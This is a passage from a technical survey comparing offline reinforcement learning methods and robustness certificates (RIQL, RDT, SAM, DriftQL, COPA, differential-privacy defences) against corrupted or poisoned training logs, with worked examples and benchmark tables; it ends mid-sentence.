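RDT uses one set of hyperparameters for each combination of task group and attacked entry, so it needs less tuning than RIQL, which is tuned for every robot and attack. But RDT turns on action correction only when actions are corrupted and reward correction only when rewards are corrupted, so its scores under single-entry attacks depend on knowing which entry the attacker altered. RDT also leads when all three entries are corrupted, scoring about 100% higher than both Decision Transformer and RIQL on Kitchen and Adroit under adversarial attacks.

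One experiment also disturbs the robot's observations after training, unlike the other tests in this section. RDT's scores stay stable up to the largest disturbance, while those of RIQL and Decision Transformer drop considerably. The paper gives no bound on RDT's loss.

### Repairing the log

Halfway through training, RDT starts replacing suspicious actions and rewards in the dataset with its own predictions. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of its prediction errors and computes z = (δ − μ)/σ for each error δ. If z is too large, the prediction permanently replaces the recorded action or reward. When RDT replaces a reward, it also recalculates the return-to-go.

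The paper's rule flags a record when z exceeds a threshold of about 5 or 6 multiplied by σ. The extra σ looks like a slip, but without it a threshold of 6 would flag only records more than six standard deviations above the mean. Whatever the distribution of errors, those can be at most 2.7% of the records at a time, and the attack alters 30%. With σ = 0.2, the printed rule flags everything more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which can catch far more, but the threshold then depends on the units of the actions. In the paper's test with false actions, the difference between the repaired log and the clean one fell almost to zero, so the code must catch most of the false actions.

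Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (*ADG*, 2025) repairs the dataset before learning begins. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time, and it normally trains on clean examples. The ambient version instead trains on the corrupted log and learns to distinguish clean samples from corrupted ones. Any offline method can then train on the recovered data. *ADG* reports gains on D4RL across types, scales and rates of corruption, and states that in most cases ordinary algorithms trained on the recovered data outperform their robust variants. Xu and Chen point out that this approach adds a substantial processing step.

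The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues still applies after repair, because the corrupted log in their construction looks just like a clean one and a diffusion model cannot detect the corruption. Repair can help when false records look different from genuine ones, as in the benchmark, where independent noise breaks the usual relation between a state, an action and what follows.

### Looking for flat minima

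Xu and Chen change the optimizer but not the logged data or the losses. They hypothesize that corruption creates sharp minima, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply. They therefore use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes the gradient g of the loss, moves the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖, computes the gradient again at that point, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights.

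Suppose a loss with one weight θ equals 50θ² near a sharp minimum at θ = 0 and 0.1 + 0.5(θ − 3)² near a flat minimum at θ = 3. Minimizing the loss itself favors the sharp minimum, where the loss is 0. But within a distance of ρ = 0.1, the loss rises to 0.5 around the sharp minimum and only to 0.105 around the flat one, so SAM favors the flat one.

A flat minimum can still give the wrong estimate. If a single estimate is fitted by squared error to the targets 9, 10, 10, 11 and a corrupted −60, the only minimum is at −4, and SAM ends up there too. If the method helps, it is more likely because a smoother value network reacts less to false inputs. The evidence for smoothness is a plot of returns around one trained IQL agent on Halfcheetah, and there is no theorem.

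Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the value network V. In an ablation with RIQL on Halfcheetah with random state noise, this raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it only to the policy or only to the Q-networks lowered the score to about 23.

The main experiments use the full medium-replay logs and three seeds. They corrupt either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards, each in a separate random 30% of records. Both settings have random and adversarial versions. SAM raises IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random attacks and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial ones. Almost half of the adversarial gain comes from one Hopper setting in which the score has a standard deviation of 28.

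The gain for RIQL is smaller, from 34.0 to 39.5 under random attacks and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial ones. RIQL does worse with SAM in four of the twelve settings, although Xu and Chen call the improvement consistent. They choose ρ separately for each robot and for random and adversarial attacks, which a user who does not know the attack cannot do.

Xu and Chen's low baseline also weakens their evidence for SAM. When only states are corrupted, RIQL with SAM averages 39.3 under random attacks and 50.4 under adversarial ones, compared with 33.5 and 43.2 in their rerun of plain RIQL. But Yang and colleagues had published 39.4 and 52.2 for plain RIQL, so the gain from SAM is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method.

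### A one-step generative policy

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftQL, a method developed for clean data and then tested on worse data. Its policy network turns a state and random noise into an action, so different noise gives different actions for the same state. During training, the network generates 32 candidate actions per state. One loss moves each candidate towards the recorded action and away from the other candidates, and a second loss moves all of them towards higher Q-values.

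Suppose the recorded action is 0.5 and there are only two candidates, 0.2 and 0.6. Attraction alone would move both to 0.5. Repulsion subtracts the gap of 0.4 from the lower candidate and adds it to the upper one, which gives targets of 0.1 and 0.9. These average to the recorded action but remain separate. The policy can therefore keep several distinct good actions, whereas RIQL, with a single output per state, can keep only one.

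Houssaini and colleagues tested DriftQL on two tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark: moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. They replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones. DriftQL had the highest success rate on the cube task at all three levels. In the maze, ReBRAC, which penalizes its policy for straying from the recorded actions, did better than DriftQL at 20% and 30%, but DriftQL did best at 40%. Houssaini and colleagues describe this as more graceful degradation. Their main results are averages over eight random seeds.

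The records of these random actions may be accurate. Houssaini and colleagues describe the attack as a change to the rule that collects the data. If the simulator carried out the random actions, each record correctly shows what followed, so the log just contains more bad behaviour and the contamination level ε is zero. If Houssaini and colleagues instead changed the action labels afterwards, ε is between 0.2 and 0.4.

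The test does not cover corrupted states, rewards or next states, and DriftQL has no specific defence against them. It trains its Q-networks by ordinary Bellman regression, without a Huber loss to limit the influence of extreme targets. The baselines do not include RIQL, and Houssaini and colleagues prove no robustness guarantee.

### Scores against RIQL

The table gives normalized scores averaged over Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. All rows use medium-replay data, a corruption rate of 30% for each altered entry and a scale of 1.

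| Method | Altered entries | Attack | Share of the log used | Seeds | RIQL | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | one of four | random | all | 4 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| TRACER | one of four | adversarial | all | 4 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| TRACER | all four | random | all | 4 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| TRACER | all four | adversarial | all | 4 | 17.3 | 20.6 |
| RIQL with SAM | state | random | all | 3 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
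| RIQL with SAM | state | adversarial | all | 3 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| RIQL with SAM | state, action and reward | random | all | 3 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| RIQL with SAM | state, action and reward | adversarial | all | 3 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| RDT | one of three | random | 10% | 4 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| RDT | one of three | adversarial | 10% | 4 | 12.1 | 25.7 |

Only the two scores within a row are directly comparable. RDT learned from a tenth of the data, and neither paper tests the other's method, so RDT's score of 28.0 does not show that it is worse than TRACER. The mixtures of attacks also differ, because TRACER's includes false next states, the attack that hurts IQL most, whereas the mixture in the SAM experiments leaves next states intact.

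RDT has the largest lead over RIQL in the table, though the caveat about how it uses correction applies. TRACER's lead with one false entry is smaller than the gap of about 6 points between the two published RIQL averages for random state noise (39.4 and 33.5).

The table omits recovery by diffusion because it is a preparation step whose scores depend on the algorithm trained afterwards. DriftQL's corruption results are success rates on other tasks, so they cannot be compared with the scores in the table. On clean D4RL data for the walking robots, DriftQL averages 81, about the same as IQL's 82 and below ReBRAC's 90, but these scores do not measure how well it would perform with altered next states.

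## Certificates for a trained policy

The suboptimality bounds for linear problems hold for every log that meets their assumptions, but they often exceed the highest possible return. A certificate is a narrower guarantee, computed after training for one policy and one log. It gives how many trajectories an adversary could poison without changing the policy's action in a given state, or without pushing its return below a given level. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced such certificates for offline reinforcement learning with a finite set of actions, and lets the adversary change whole trajectories.

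### Fifty policies and a vote

The method works with any offline learning algorithm:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of u parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the trajectory's own contents. For video games, the rule adds up all pixel values and takes the remainder after division by u.
2. Train one policy on each part.
3. In every state, take the action with the most votes among the u policies. Ties go to whichever action comes first in a fixed order.

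Under the rule in step 1, adding or removing one trajectory keeps every other trajectory in the same part, so it affects only one part and therefore one vote. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which the adversary chooses that vote.

Suppose the workshop's 500 two-day episodes are split into 50 parts of about ten each, and the 20 records of servicing a worn machine fall in 15 of those parts. If only the 15 policies trained on those parts choose to service a worn machine on day 1, the vote is 35 to 15 for running it. Each vote that switches to servicing narrows the gap by two.

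| Changed votes | Run | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 |
| 9 | 26 | 24 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 26 |

The certificate is 10 changes if running wins ties and 9 if servicing does. In general, with n_a votes for the winning action a, it is

$$\bar K=\Big\lfloor\tfrac12\Big(n_a-\max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'\text{ wins ties against }a]\big)\Big)\Big\rfloor.$$

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the original may be in one part and its replacement in another. Ten changes therefore cover five replaced trajectories, or 1% of the log, under strong contamination.

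Wu and colleagues prove that the formula is tight, in the sense that for some learning algorithm one change beyond the certified number flips the action. An ordinary algorithm may withstand more changes. Using a robust algorithm such as RIQL on each part raises the certificate only if it widens the margin of the vote, because the formula assumes that any change to a part can flip that part's vote.

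The certificate guarantees that the action is stable, but not that it is good. In the example, running a worn machine on day 1 is the worse choice. A single policy trained on the whole log would have 20 records of the better action to learn from. Splitting the log leaves most voters with none of those records, so the vote picks the worse action and the certificate guarantees that this choice is stable.

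### The price of small parts

Even a unanimous vote among u policies certifies at most u/2 changes. Replacing a fraction ε of N trajectories counts as 2εN changes, so tolerating it requires u to be at least 4εN, and each part then holds at most 1/(4ε) trajectories. For ε = 1% that limit is 25 trajectories, and a larger dataset increases the number of policies but not the limit on each one's training data.

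In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Atari games Freeway (crossing a road) and Breakout (hitting bricks with a ball) and on Highway, a driving simulator. The table gives their results for 50 parts and DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. Returns are averages over 20 runs.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of one policy trained on the whole log | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
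| Return of the vote | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Certified changes per step, average | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The loss of return in Breakout is uncertain because the single policy's return there has a standard deviation of 117. Even the largest certificate at any step covered only about 0.02% of the 121,892 logged trajectories in Freeway and about 0.01% of the 209,049 in Breakout. Each of the 50 Atari policies trained for as many updates as the single one, so training took 50 times as much compute, and a few of the Freeway policies failed to learn.

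Certificates are smallest in states where the policies disagree. Wu and colleagues therefore also pool votes over the last few steps. In their example, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state, so changing one policy's vote can flip the action. Over the last seven steps, however, the votes total 36 to 6. Corrupting one policy can shift the margin of 30 by at most 14, so the certificate rises to 2. Pooling helps slightly in Freeway, where the best action rarely changes. In Breakout, pooling four steps cut the return from 60 to 15, and in Highway from 29 to 13, because both tasks require quick reactions.

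### From one action to a whole game

A certified return is harder to compute than a certified action because, once an attack changes one action, the game continues in states that the original policy never reached, where the votes may be close.

Consider a game with two decisions in which the majority's action always earns 1 and the other action earns 0. The first vote is 35 to 15. The majority's action leads to state X, where the vote is 30 to 20, and the other action leads to state Y, where the vote is 28 to 22. If ties go to the original majority, the outcomes of these votes stay the same when up to 10, 5 and 3 voters switch, respectively.

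| Changes | What can go wrong | Certified return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | nothing | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | the action in X | 1 |
| 11 or more | the first action, then the action in Y | 0 |

The search by Wu and colleagues builds such a table by raising the number of changes step by step, following every branch that becomes possible and recording the lowest return at the end of any branch. With more than two actions, it must also determine which of them could win. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes and the adversary can make five changes. Switching five votes from the first action to the third would put the third ahead of the first, but the second would still have more votes than either. The third action would need six switched votes, three from each of the others, to catch up with both, so the search can leave it out.

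The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 steps of Breakout. On clean data, the vote of 50 DQN policies earned 4 points in those steps of Freeway and 2 in those of Breakout. Highway episodes last 30 steps, so they certified whole episodes. The search also needs an environment without randomness, so it cannot be used for the workshop, where a good machine wears out by chance. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the next states instead, which would give a bound that holds only with high probability.

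The bound can be lower than the true worst case because the search computes the possible actions separately for each state. This in effect lets the adversary corrupt a different set of policies in each state, whereas a real attack corrupts one set for the whole game.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each trajectory by adding noise during training instead of splitting the log. They use differential privacy, a property that researchers developed to keep trained models from revealing individual records. A randomized training procedure M has it if, for any two logs D and D̃ that differ in at most r trajectories and any set S of possible policies,

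$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\ell}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S]+\delta.$$

The privacy loss ℓ usually goes by the letter ε, which here already stands for the contamination level. If ℓ is 0.69 and δ is negligible, poisoning r trajectories can at most double or halve the probability of any outcome. The expected return is an integral of such probabilities, so it can at most halve too. For returns between 0 and b, the general bound is

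$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;e^{-\ell}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big),$$

where J(π) is the expected return after training on D and J(π̃) the expected return after training on D̃. This replaces the tree search, so it also covers random environments, continuous actions and full-length games.

To get this property, the training procedure computes the update from each sampled trajectory separately, caps its length, averages the updates and adds normally distributed noise. In the simplest accounting, ℓ grows in proportion to r, so tolerating 70 trajectories at ℓ = 0.69 leaves about 0.01 for each. Liu and colleagues mostly use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the loss more tightly over many updates. With DQN and medium noise in Freeway, it certifies an average of 59 trajectories per step, compared with 0.7 for the basic version.

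Certifying an action again involves a vote. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with independent noise and use the vote shares to estimate the probability that the procedure produces each action. In a game with three actions, even a unanimous vote shows only that the winning action has a probability of at least 85%, at their 99.9% confidence level. They then find the largest r for which the winning action is guaranteed to remain the most likely.

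They also reran the vote of Wu and colleagues, using their own much smaller logs. For DQN, the table compares this vote with the noise level that gives about the same return.

| Game | Method | Clean return | Certified trajectories per step, average | Certified trajectories, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | no defence | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | vote of 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
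| Freeway | noise 2.0 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | no defence | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | vote of 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The paper's claim that its certificates are about five times larger applies to the best steps. On average, the improvement is nearly sixfold in Freeway but only 15% in Breakout. Both defences reduce the clean return by about a sixth.

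### What fraction of the log?

In their main result, Liu and colleagues certify that the return drops by less than 50% with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout, compared with 0.008% and 0.0075% for the earlier method. Most of this difference probably comes from the size of the logs. Their logs have 976 and 3,648 trajectories, so the new certificates cover about 70 and 75 poisoned trajectories. The earlier percentages are consistent with the original logs of 121,892 and 209,049 trajectories, where they correspond to about 10 and 16. The gain is therefore about sevenfold in Freeway and fivefold in Breakout when counted in trajectories, compared with 900-fold and 270-fold when measured in percentages. The older certificates also cover only the opening part of each game.

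The tolerable fraction of false records is much smaller when they are scattered across trajectories. Liu and colleagues also certify against changes to single transitions, and report that the tolerable number of changed transitions is about ten times that of changed trajectories. In Freeway that would be about 700 of 2 million transitions, or 0.035%.

For Halfcheetah, which has continuous actions, they trained IQL with noise, which lowered the average return from 96.5 to 87.0. They then poisoned the rewards in some trajectories and compared the measured return with the certified return.

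| Poisoned trajectories | Random rewards | Rewards with flipped sign | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The measured returns stay well above the certificate, as they should. The two simple reward attacks are probably not the worst possible, so the gap does not show how loose the certificate is.

The certified returns may be too high. They start from an estimate of J(π) based on 500 games, ten for each of the 50 policies. A valid lower bound subtracts a margin for sampling error, here up to 9% of the highest possible return. The published formula adds the margin, which would make the certificates too high if the code does the same. The 9% figure is also valid only if the 500 games are independent, but ten games by the same policy share its training noise. With 50 independent draws, the margin would be up to 28%.

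### Beside a suboptimality bound

Certificates need far weaker assumptions than the bounds of Zhang and colleagues. They require no linear features, coverage or regression oracle, and the vote works even with unbounded rewards. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes the contamination level ε as an input, whereas a certificate gives the tolerable number of changes to the log as an output. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the log contains fewer changes than that.

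The two-armed bandit that defeats learners without knowledge of ε illustrates this. Arm 1 looks better but has only 100 of the 1,000 records. If the records are split into 50 parts of 20, about six parts contain no record of arm 1, so the vote for arm 1 is about 44 to 6. That certifies 19 changes, or nine replaced records. The vote and the certificate are the same whether the rewards for arm 1 are genuine or the adversary forged all 100. If they are forged, arm 1 gives no reward, but the certificate is still correct because 100 forgeries exceed its limit.

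A suboptimality bound compares the learned policy with a good policy in the clean environment, whereas a certificate for an action compares that action with the one the same procedure would have chosen after training on a slightly different log. The comparison works in both directions, so if a poisoned log differs from the unknown clean one by no more changes than the certificate allows, the clean log would have led to the same action. Wu and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as a case where such a guarantee matters.

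A certified return, by contrast, requires access to the clean environment, either to follow the branches of the search or to play the 500 games. Anyone with that access can measure the return of their trained policy directly. The certificate is therefore most useful to someone who trusts the current log and wants to know how much damage an attack on it could do before the next training run.

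## Comparing the bounds with the benchmark results

A certificate gives a number for one policy and one log. The suboptimality bounds also give numbers when the benchmark's settings are substituted into them, but most are far larger than the largest loss possible for a robot. Yet RIQL keeps about four fifths of the score it gets on clean data when an attacker alters 30% of the records.

### The bounds at benchmark settings

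The IQL theorem of Yang and colleagues has a corruption term of 2R_max/(1−γ)² times √(Mζ/N). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is

$$20{,}000\,\sqrt{M\zeta/N}.$$

Discounted returns lie between 0 and 100, so the term is informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.000025. The adversarial reward attack flips the sign of 30% of the rewards. A reward of 1 becomes −1, and this change of 2 is counted with a factor of 2 in ζ, so ζ/N is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Even with M = 1, its smallest possible value, the term is then about 22,000, or 220 times the largest possible loss. The version of the term that is linear in ζ/N is informative up to 0.0025, but the attack's ζ/N is 480 times larger than that.

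The other bounds also depend on the horizon H and the feature dimension d. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so H = 1,000. The table uses d = 17, the number of coordinates in Halfcheetah's state, as a stand-in. Features that make the robot a linear MDP would probably need many more coordinates, and all these bounds grow with d. The table also assumes the best possible coverage (ξ = 1/17) and no reward noise, and sets the constants to 1.

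| Result | Largest possible loss | Corruption term with 30% of reward signs flipped | Share of flipped rewards at which the term reaches the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, as published | 100 | 22,000 | 6 in a million |
| IQL, linear version | 100 | 48,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| R-LSVI, as published | 1,000 | 5.1 billion | 6 in 100 million |
| R-LSVI, with one factor of H less | 1,000 | 5.1 million | 6 in 100,000 |
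| CR-PEVI, well-explored data | 1 | 10 | 3 in 100 |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | 1,000 | 5,100 | 6 in 100 |

The published guarantee for R-LSVI would cover a single corrupted record only if the log had at least 17 million records, and Hopper's log has about 400,000. The theorem also requires ε to be below ξ, so it does not apply at a corruption rate of 30%.

Ye and colleagues' bound for CR-PEVI comes closest to the benchmark results because ζ depends on the size of each alteration. In their setting, returns are at most 1, so one flipped reward changes a target by only 0.002. An altered next state can change a target by up to 1, and for that attack the tolerable share of altered data falls to 6 in 100,000, the same as for the tighter R-LSVI bound.

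Both bounds would be uninformative even on a clean log, mainly because they grow so quickly with the horizon. The sampling term for R-LSVI falls below 1,000 only after about 5 trillion records. The one for CR-PEVI falls below 1 only after about 5 billion episodes, while Halfcheetah's log has about 200.

The lower bound limits every algorithm, including RIQL. In a table with 17 state-action pairs, the five rarest hold at most 5/17, or 29%, of the records. An adversary who can corrupt 30% of the records can overwrite all of these, leaving no genuine information about pairs the best policy may depend on. At the benchmark's corruption rate, the lower bound therefore allows a loss on the order of the whole return. The benchmark scores don't contradict this, because the bound describes the hardest problem under the worst attack.

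### Spread and concentrated attacks

The benchmark attacks pick records at random, so about 30% of the records in every part of the log are false. The adversary in the lower bound alters only records of one rare state-action pair. If that pair makes up 1% of the log, altering 0.5% of all records makes half of the pair's records false. A random attack would have to alter 50% of all records to do the same, a hundred times as many.

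When the attack is spread out, genuine records usually keep a local majority. If 30% of records are false on average, the false ones form a majority in 16% of groups of five records, 1.7% of groups of 20, and about one in 100,000 groups of 100. Minimizing the Huber loss with a small threshold gives an estimate that behaves like a median, so its error is limited in most places.

Because ζ adds up absolute gaps, it does not account for alterations that cancel out. Flipping the sign of rewards preserves the average ranking of policies until half of the rewards are altered, and flipping and doubling them preserves it until a third are. At a rate of 30%, the doubling raises ζ/N from 1.2 to 1.8 and the IQL bound by only 22%, but it cuts IQL's score by more than half on both Walker2d and Hopper. RIQL's score falls only from 85.0 to 81.1 on Walker2d, but from 65.8 to 35.5 on Hopper. A median-like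 estimate should suffer less than a mean because 70% of the rewards are still genuine, but the Hopper result shows that this protection is incomplete.

For next states, the worst case in ζ is even further from what happens in the experiment. The definition takes the largest gap over all value functions with values between 0 and 100, including functions that jump from 0 to 100 between two neighboring states. Moving one joint angle by a thousandth of a degree can therefore add as much to ζ as replacing the state entirely. A trained value network usually changes gradually from state to state, so small shifts in the next state should have small effects on the target.

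### Good policies from wrong rewards

Scores under reward attacks may also be high because the task needs little reward information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They trained about 16,000 agents on the altered and original datasets. Several methods still learned good policies from the wrong rewards, and on some Hopper datasets they did better with them than with the true ones.

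Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions whose consequences the log does not show, and it looks ahead, so it also avoids actions that lead to such situations later. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c}\le 0,$$

where r̃ is the logged reward, right or wrong, and c is 1 for state-action pairs outside the log and 0 for those inside. They call this constraint a survival instinct. If all policies that stay inside the log are good, the learned policy is good whatever the rewards are.

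The workshop example shows both outcomes. If someone deletes the 100 service records, the only policy that stays within the logged state-action pairs is to run the machine every day, which earns 0.76 even if every recorded profit is wrong. The full log contains all four state-action pairs, so the constraint rules out nothing. If someone negates all the profits in that log, the policy that looks best in the corrupted data is to service the machine every day, which earns 0.2 instead of 0.80.

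Coverage therefore has two opposite effects. In the bounds of Zhang and colleagues, better coverage reduces the damage an adversary can do, because genuine records outweigh the false ones in every direction. When most or all rewards are wrong, better coverage does harm, because it gives the learner more bad policies to choose from. In the tree from their lower bound, for example, every action appears in the log and an agent can repeat a bad one forever, so staying inside the log does not help the agent find the best action.

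Logs from simulated robots often have the helpful kind of bias. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, and Hopper's reward includes 1 for every step it stays up, so longer episodes have higher returns. Li and colleagues trained a tabular pessimistic method on imperfect data from a small grid world with a key as the goal and lava as a hazard. The method reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while imitation learning failed. Trajectories that touched the lava ended early, and the method assigned low values to short trajectories.

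### What this implies for the reward attacks

The corruption tests mostly use medium-replay data. Li and colleagues found that the bias is weaker in this data for Hopper and Walker2d, since it contains many ways of staying upright. Halfcheetah cannot fall and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so episode length does not indicate quality. On the Halfcheetah datasets, methods trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

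The table gives the average episode length on medium-replay data, where 1,000 is the maximum. ATAC is a provably pessimistic actor-critic method. In the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the records in which the robot falls, so that falling would count as leaving the logged data. The last column shows the effect of that deletion alone. They did not run this check for Decision Transformer, which does not use the end-of-episode signal.

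| Robot | Method | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated | True rewards, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATAC | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | IQL | 599 | 223 | 22 | 88 | 101 |
| Hopper | Decision Transformer | 935 | 742 | 836 | 826 | – |
| Walker2d | ATAC | 923 | 968 | 968 | 817 | 986 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 660 | 314 | 211 | 120 | 42 |
| Walker2d | Decision Transformer | 776 | 756 | 842 | 741 | – |

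ATAC and Decision Transformer stay upright for most of the episode whatever the rewards are. Decision Transformer's scores of 65.5 on Walker2d and 78.0 on Hopper under the random reward attack may therefore be due more to this tendency than to resistance against false rewards. However, a robot can stay upright and still score poorly if it hardly moves forward. Li and colleagues report that scores on these datasets were generally lower with wrong rewards than with true ones.

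IQL is harder to judge. It falls early with wrong rewards, which suggests that its scores under the 30% attack depend on the remaining genuine rewards. But it falls just as early with the true rewards when the records of falls are deleted, and on Walker2d it does better with zero rewards than with true ones. The deletion may therefore explain most of IQL's poor results in this test. Yang and colleagues do not mention deleting such records, so their IQL and RIQL probably trained on them.

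The bias is stronger in some other datasets. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, IQL survives for 989 steps when trained with zero rewards and 1,000 when trained with true ones. So a high score there after a reward attack, such as IQL's 110.7, is weak evidence that a method is robust to false rewards.

The size of false rewards also matters. The theorem of Li and colleagues covers false rewards between −1 and 1, and it requires the penalty for leaving the logged data to be large in comparison. Yang and colleagues cite this work when they explain why their random rewards are so large. Rewards of that size may overpower the survival instinct.

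Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards, to separate what it learns from rewards from what it gains by staying within the logged data. The resulting score would give corruption tests a baseline. For example, a method might score 100 on clean data, 90 with 30% false rewards and 60 when all rewards are false. With 30% false rewards, it keeps 90% of its score but only 75% of the 40 points that depend on rewards. Imitation is a weaker baseline, because several methods beat it without any reward information.

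The protection does not extend to the other attacks, because Li and colleagues assume that the recorded states, actions and next states are genuine. If an attacker alters next states, a safe action may seem to lead to states outside the log, and a pessimistic learner may then avoid it.

### Tuning as a substitute for ε

IQL and RIQL need neither ε nor ζ, unlike the pessimistic algorithms with proved bounds. This may be less of a practical advantage than it looks, because Yang and colleagues apparently tuned RIQL by its return in the clean simulator, which can provide more information than ε.

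In the two-armed bandit, a learner that knows ε still loses 0.5 in the clean world. If one setting of a method leads to arm 1 and another to arm 2, someone who can try both policies in the real environment will pick the better arm in both worlds without learning ε.

If Yang and colleagues tested each of RIQL's 24 combinations of settings with four seeds and ten evaluation episodes, they used up to 960,000 steps of the clean simulator for each robot and attack, more than twice the number of records in Hopper's log. Tuning gains less from these steps than an online learner would from training on them, because it can only use them to choose among 24 trained policies.

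There is little sign that the tuned values vary with the amount of corruption. The main RIQL experiments all use a corruption rate of 30%, so they cannot test this, and the tuned weights of UWMSG moved in the wrong direction as ζ grew. RIQL's settings depend more on which entry is altered. Yang and colleagues found that a Huber threshold of 0.1 generally worked best for altered states and actions, and 1 for altered next states. No theorem assumes that the learner knows which entry the attacker altered.

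Selecting settings by their clean returns also adds noise. Li and colleagues tuned on two seeds and then reported results from ten new ones. For PSPI, another pessimistic actor-critic method, trained with random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert data, the best setting scored 101.1 on the tuning seeds and only 58.8 on the new ones. This is probably an extreme case, but it shows why papers should report scores from new seeds. Even with new seeds, a method still benefits from having its settings chosen in the clean environment.

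### Which entry does the most harm

In the IQL theorem, an altered next state can add 200 to ζ, while a random reward adds about 30 on average and a flipped reward adds 4. Corrupting next states should therefore do more harm than corrupting rewards. The theorem gives no usable prediction for altered states and actions on these robots. Hardly any state occurs twice in a continuous space, so the one action recorded in a state has probability 1 in the log, which makes the ratio ζ′ infinite even for clean data.

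The table gives IQL's average normalized scores under random attacks. The maze tests alter 20% of the records, with smaller shifts for states and next states.

| Data | State altered | Action altered | Reward altered | Next state altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, medium-replay | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| Three robots, medium-expert | 55.1 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 83.5 |
| Four mazes | 4.8 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 |

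The prediction holds in the first row and, by a smaller margin, in the second. In the second row, altered states do far more harm than altered next states, although the attacks are the same as in the first. In the mazes, false rewards do more harm than false next states. The only true reward comes at the goal, so random rewards of up to 30 can easily hide it. The smaller shifts in next states may also contribute. ζ depends on the attack and the reward scale, so it cannot reflect such differences between tasks.

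RIQL scores lowest with altered states in all three groups (39.4, 85.7 and 20.7), as regression theory predicts for the Huber loss.

### How scores fall as the corruption rate rises

When Yang and colleagues raised the rate of random attacks on Walker2d from 0 to 50%, RIQL was the most robust method, especially against attacks on rewards and next states. The ensemble methods EDAC and MSG were very sensitive to attacks on states, rewards or next states, even at a rate of 10%.

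In theory, the loss could grow in proportion to either ε or √ε. If the loss is 60 points at ε = 50%, then at 10% it would be 12 points if proportional to ε and 27 if proportional to √ε. A collapse at 10% fits neither and looks more like a threshold, which could arise when errors in the value estimates start to reinforce each other from one update to the next. The linear theorems don't cover this failure, because the algorithms they analyze fit each step of the horizon once and never update a network on its own estimates.

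The range from 10% to 50% is also too narrow to distinguish a linear loss from a √ε loss. If the score drops by 60 points over this range, a linear loss would be 15 points between 10% and 20%, and a √ε loss would be 20. In another published test on Hopper, RIQL's score rose by 12 points when the rate increased from 10% to 20%, so noise alone can exceed this 5-point difference.

### Pessimistic ensembles

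Theorists recommend pessimism for logs with partial coverage, but the pessimistic ensembles are among the worst methods on corrupted data. On medium-expert data under random attacks, the ensembles EDAC and MSG have average scores of 19.4 and 7.6, while imitation averages 69.3.

An ensemble's penalty has no term in ε, and the disagreement between its networks tends to shrink as the log grows. The workshop log has 350 records of running a worn machine, which give a standard error of about 0.011. Ten false profits, each off by 1, shift the mean by 0.029, or 2.7 standard errors. In a log a hundred times longer with the same share of false records, the shift is still 0.029 but equals 27 standard errors. A penalty of two standard errors therefore offsets most of the error in the short log but little of it in the long one.

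This may not be the main reason for the failures. Scores near zero mean the robot does about as well as a random policy, and a moderate bias in the values would probably not cause that. Both methods also let the policy choose actions outside the log, where a false value can spread. The failures are not evidence against every form of pessimism, since ATAC and PSPI coped best with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues did not test those two methods with altered states or next states, and Yang and colleagues did not include them, so we cannot tell from the two sets of experiments which kind of pessimism holds up under corruption.

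### An experiment that would test the bounds

A direct test of the lower bound would compare a concentrated attack with a random one at the same budget:

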